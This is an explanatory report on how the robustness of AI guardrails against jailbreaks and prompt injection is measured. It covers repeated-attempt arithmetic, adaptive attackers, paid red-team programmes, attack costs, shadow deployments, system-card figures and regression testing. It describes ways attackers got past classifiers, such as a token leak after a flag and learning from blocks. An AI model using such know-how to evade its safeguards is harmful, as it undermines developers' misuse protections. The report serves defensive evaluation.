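All of these comparisons used attacks that were fixed before the test began. The detection rate is therefore an average over past attempts, many of them written for other systems. That average matters much less to an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack according to how the defence responds. Such an attacker needs only one input that works and can keep looking for it. Fomin writes that Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, and that they argued static tests overstate robustness.

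### What 99% means over 100 attempts

Suppose a guardrail stops 99% of attacks, and each attempt has the same chance of passing regardless of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a guardrail stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% over 10 attempts and about 63% over 100. A guardrail that stops 99.9% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but it is about 63% again if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts.

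Real attempts aren't independent, so the 63% can be far too high or too low. In an invented example, an attacker has 100 templates, and the guardrail always catches 99 of them and always passes the last. A recorded test with equal numbers of attacks from each template gives a detection rate of 99%, whatever the attacker does next:

| What the attacker does | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
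| Sends 100 versions of one template, chosen at random | 1% |
| Picks a template at random for each of 100 attempts | 63% |
| Tries each template once | 100% |

An attacker who learns from blocked attempts is also more likely to get through. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of passing, and the attacker learns enough from each block to add 0.1 percentage points to the next attempt's chance, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 99.8%.

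The operator can also react. If the operator suspends an account after five flags and the attacker can't open another, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of succeeding before the suspension, assuming independent attempts. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response alongside its real-time classifiers. A detection rate on recorded attacks doesn't include the effect of any of these measures.

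The formula can be far off, as published results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reports, from Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and risks), that a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the success rate would pass 78% after eight attempts and be practically 100% after 200, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. Some tasks were probably easy to hijack and others very hard. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

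In a coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts, so an average success rate across both settings would poorly represent either one.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The improvement looks real, but we can't calculate the rate after 1,000 attempts from these figures. The article also reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, and that limit applies only to attackers like those in the test.

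### Paying people to attack

Developers usually measure resistance to a live attacker with a red-team programme, in which they invite people to attack the system for a limited time and pay for successful attacks. Anthropic's programmes target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a field. The concern is that someone without expertise could use one to get help with every step of building a weapon.

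*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of them. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants worked for a total of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions.

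The paper's abstract reports this result alongside a rise in refusals of only 0.38 percentage points on Claude.ai, but the two figures come from different guardrails. The prototype that people attacked refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would make a product unusable. The version with few refusals followed a different policy, covering only chemical weapons, and its developers tested it on recorded and generated attacks. The model refused over 95% of the held-out attacks with these classifiers and 14% without them. That is a good score on a fixed set of attacks, but the thousands of hours of red-teaming weren't aimed at this version. Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the original policy, with false positives on about 1.74% of traffic. They caution that those results may not be representative, because the red-teaming wasn't aimed at that version either.

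Live testing found a deployment fault that a recorded test of the classifiers would have missed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. A tester who compared the classifier's verdict with the label would have counted the reply as caught.

### Counting the successes

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar programmes on four systems, including the two compared earlier, with eight questions each. They count a high-risk vulnerability when one attack answers more than five of the eight at half the detail of an unguarded model. The intervals below are 95% intervals and treat the vulnerabilities as independent:

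| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 0.050% |

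The last system has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust. They may well be right, but its rate is based on only one vulnerability, which is weak evidence. If its true rate were the same as the first system's, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time by chance.

For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also changed the programmes, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000, and giving participants the old questions with their scoring guides. These changes probably made attacking easier, so the newer systems' low rates are a little more impressive than they look. However, the systems also guarded different versions of Claude, which complicates the comparison.

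Whether a test finds any jailbreaks depends heavily on who does the testing. No participant in the programme for the two-stage cascade found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and, according to a footnote, substantial effort. An operator who read only the programme's result would have concluded that a determined attacker could not find such a jailbreak.

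Red-teamers also differ from real attackers. Those in the 2025 programme had more help, because Anthropic described the system to them and told them which of their answers had passed. But they had less reason to continue, because they could be paid for an answer with half the detail, while somebody building a weapon would want all of it.

### Time and cost to a first success

Some testers report how long it takes to find a working attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. For some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though the institute eventually broke every system it tested. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded a failure both times and would not have shown the improvement. Finding a jailbreak also took longer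 for biological misuse (5 hours) than for other harmful content (10 minutes).

Times to success have the same weakness as times to detection, because they leave out everyone who never succeeded. The single vulnerability found in Anthropic's newest system took its finder 30 hours, but all participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The finder may have been lucky or skilled, so the total is closer to what an attacker should expect to spend. It is a rough estimate, since a second vulnerability would have halved the hours per vulnerability.

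Another measure is how much an attacker would have to spend. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models with a toolkit that automatically recombines known attack components, and estimated the cost of using it to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,000.

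This spread of more than a hundredfold is far too large to be an artefact of the scoring. It applies to whole safeguarded models, including their refusal training, so we can't attribute it to the guardrails alone. A high cost also applies only to this search method. FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The toolkit falls between a recorded test and a live attacker because it searches widely but doesn't use the results as a clever person would.

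### Trial runs on real traffic

Red-teaming can't measure false alarms, because nearly all the participants are attacking. To measure them, an operator can use a shadow deployment, in which the guardrail scores live traffic and logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. Each conversation continues as it would have without the guardrail, so the replay problem doesn't arise.

Anthropic ran its newest system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. A static test set would be a poor guide to the escalation rate, which largely determines the running cost.

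Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. In a fairer comparison from their own table, the newest system refused about a third less production traffic than their version of the older design, which refused 0.073% under a similar policy. The two intermediate systems refused less than the newest one. The table's four rates come from different periods and partly from different models, so the smaller differences among them could be due to changes in traffic.

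An operator can learn little about adaptive attackers from a shadow deployment. Since the guardrail blocks nothing, attackers have no reason to change their methods in response, and the log doesn't show how they would adapt to being blocked. It also can't show how a customer would react to a false alarm. An operator can learn more by turning on blocking for a small share of users and comparing them with the rest.

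### What system cards report

System cards now give the figures a reader needs for some tests. The card for Opus 4.6 separates its prompt-injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 reports the company's first live bug bounty for prompt injection, which lasted a week. Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than its predecessor in several agent settings, but safeguards closed the gap in practice, which a test of the model alone would not have shown.

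Developers often report results for misuse classifiers in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its cyber safeguards as "comparably robust" to those on Claude Fable 5.1. It also mentions a "temporarily wider safety margin" while Anthropic works on false positives, and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The strength of that last statement depends on how many people searched for one, for how long and with what tools.

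Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses. It reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Customers can tell from these comparisons which model will interrupt them less, but not how often it will interrupt them.

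According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says that the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or a change in what users asked. If Anthropic is right about robustness, the drop does not come from more missed attacks, but a reader would need a detection rate or a red-team result to check this.

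Anthropic could provide a particularly clean comparison because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If the same red-teamers attacked both, the difference in hours or cost to a first success would mostly measure how much protection the stricter safeguards add.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a two-tier system whose first classifier only decides whether content is related to biology. A high detection rate for that classifier would show that it detects the topic, but not whether the whole system stops an attack.

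Vagueness is understandable because details about a classifier's weak points would help attackers. But hours of effort, number of attempts, success criterion and flag rate reveal much less. Cunningham and colleagues published all four for their newest system.

### Why recorded tests remain useful

A live attacker can always reuse a recorded attack, so if a guardrail misses recorded attacks that still work on the target model, the attacker can get through with the same ones. But a guardrail that catches every recorded attack may still miss new ones. Bad results on recorded attacks are therefore much stronger evidence than good results about how the guardrail will do against a live attacker.

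Recorded tests also take far less effort to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges from their red-teamers and used them to compare versions of a probe that differed in training method, number of layers and amount of smoothing. The best version let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Testing each version with another 1,700 hours of human effort would have been impractical, and chance differences between the campaigns would have hidden the differences between the probes. They used only exchanges from people whose work had never served as training data. However, when they combined the probe with other classifiers, they chose the weights using the test exchanges. Equal weights were nearly as good for the best combination, so this probably inflated the result only slightly.

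Using the same attacks every time also makes results comparable between systems and dates. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this in its jailbreak benchmark. It reports a "resilience gap", which is the share of acceptable replies without an attack minus the share under attack. The same evaluators judge both sets of replies. The MLCommons white paper describes the benchmark as a tool for continuous monitoring, not as a final score.

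Recorded attacks are hardest to replace in monitoring. A guardrail can get worse after an update to its training data, its threshold or the software around it, and rerunning recorded attacks can reveal this within minutes. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, suggests holding back a release if results get worse on the most important attack procedures and content types. This is sensible even if the operator doubts that the absolute detection rate means much, because a drop on the same attacks still needs an explanation.

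Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases. Their solution is to use automated tests for quick improvements and regularly return to human red-teaming. Fomin similarly considers tests on unseen datasets and tests with adaptive attacks complementary, since a guardrail can pass either one and fail the other.

### From live finding to recorded test

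When a red-teamer gets past the guardrail, the developer can save the whole exchange, record the versions of the guardrail and the target model, confirm that the reply was harmful, and write variants of the attack. Some variants can go into the training data and others into a test that runs before every release. The test variants show whether the fix covers more than the exact wording of the original attack.

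A test built from recorded attacks starts to become less useful as soon as the developer repairs the guardrail to catch them. A detection rate that rises from 0% to 100% on these attacks shows that the developer has fixed this weakness, but gives almost no information about the next one. Attackers who meet the repaired guardrail will switch to other methods, so the recorded attacks also become less typical of live ones.

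Attacks recorded against a strong defence may fail even on a model without one. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the queries from their 2025 programme on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% produced a harmful answer. They suspect that participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the guardrail. The other 84% therefore gave a guardrail little to prevent. With both classifiers in place, the success rate was 0.5%. Reporting this as 99.5% of attacks stopped would credit the guardrail with attempts that would have failed anyway.

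Labels on recorded attacks can become outdated when the policy changes. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level, which Anthropic describes as a departure from Fable 5. Flagging a recorded request of this kind may have been correct under the old policy but would be a false alarm under the new one. Before each use, somebody has to check the old labels against the current rules and confirm that the attack still works on the current target model.

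Old attacks are still worth keeping as regression tests, where the developer expects a detection rate near 100% and investigates any drop. To estimate how the guardrail handles new attacks, the developer can test it on recently discovered ones that were kept out of training.
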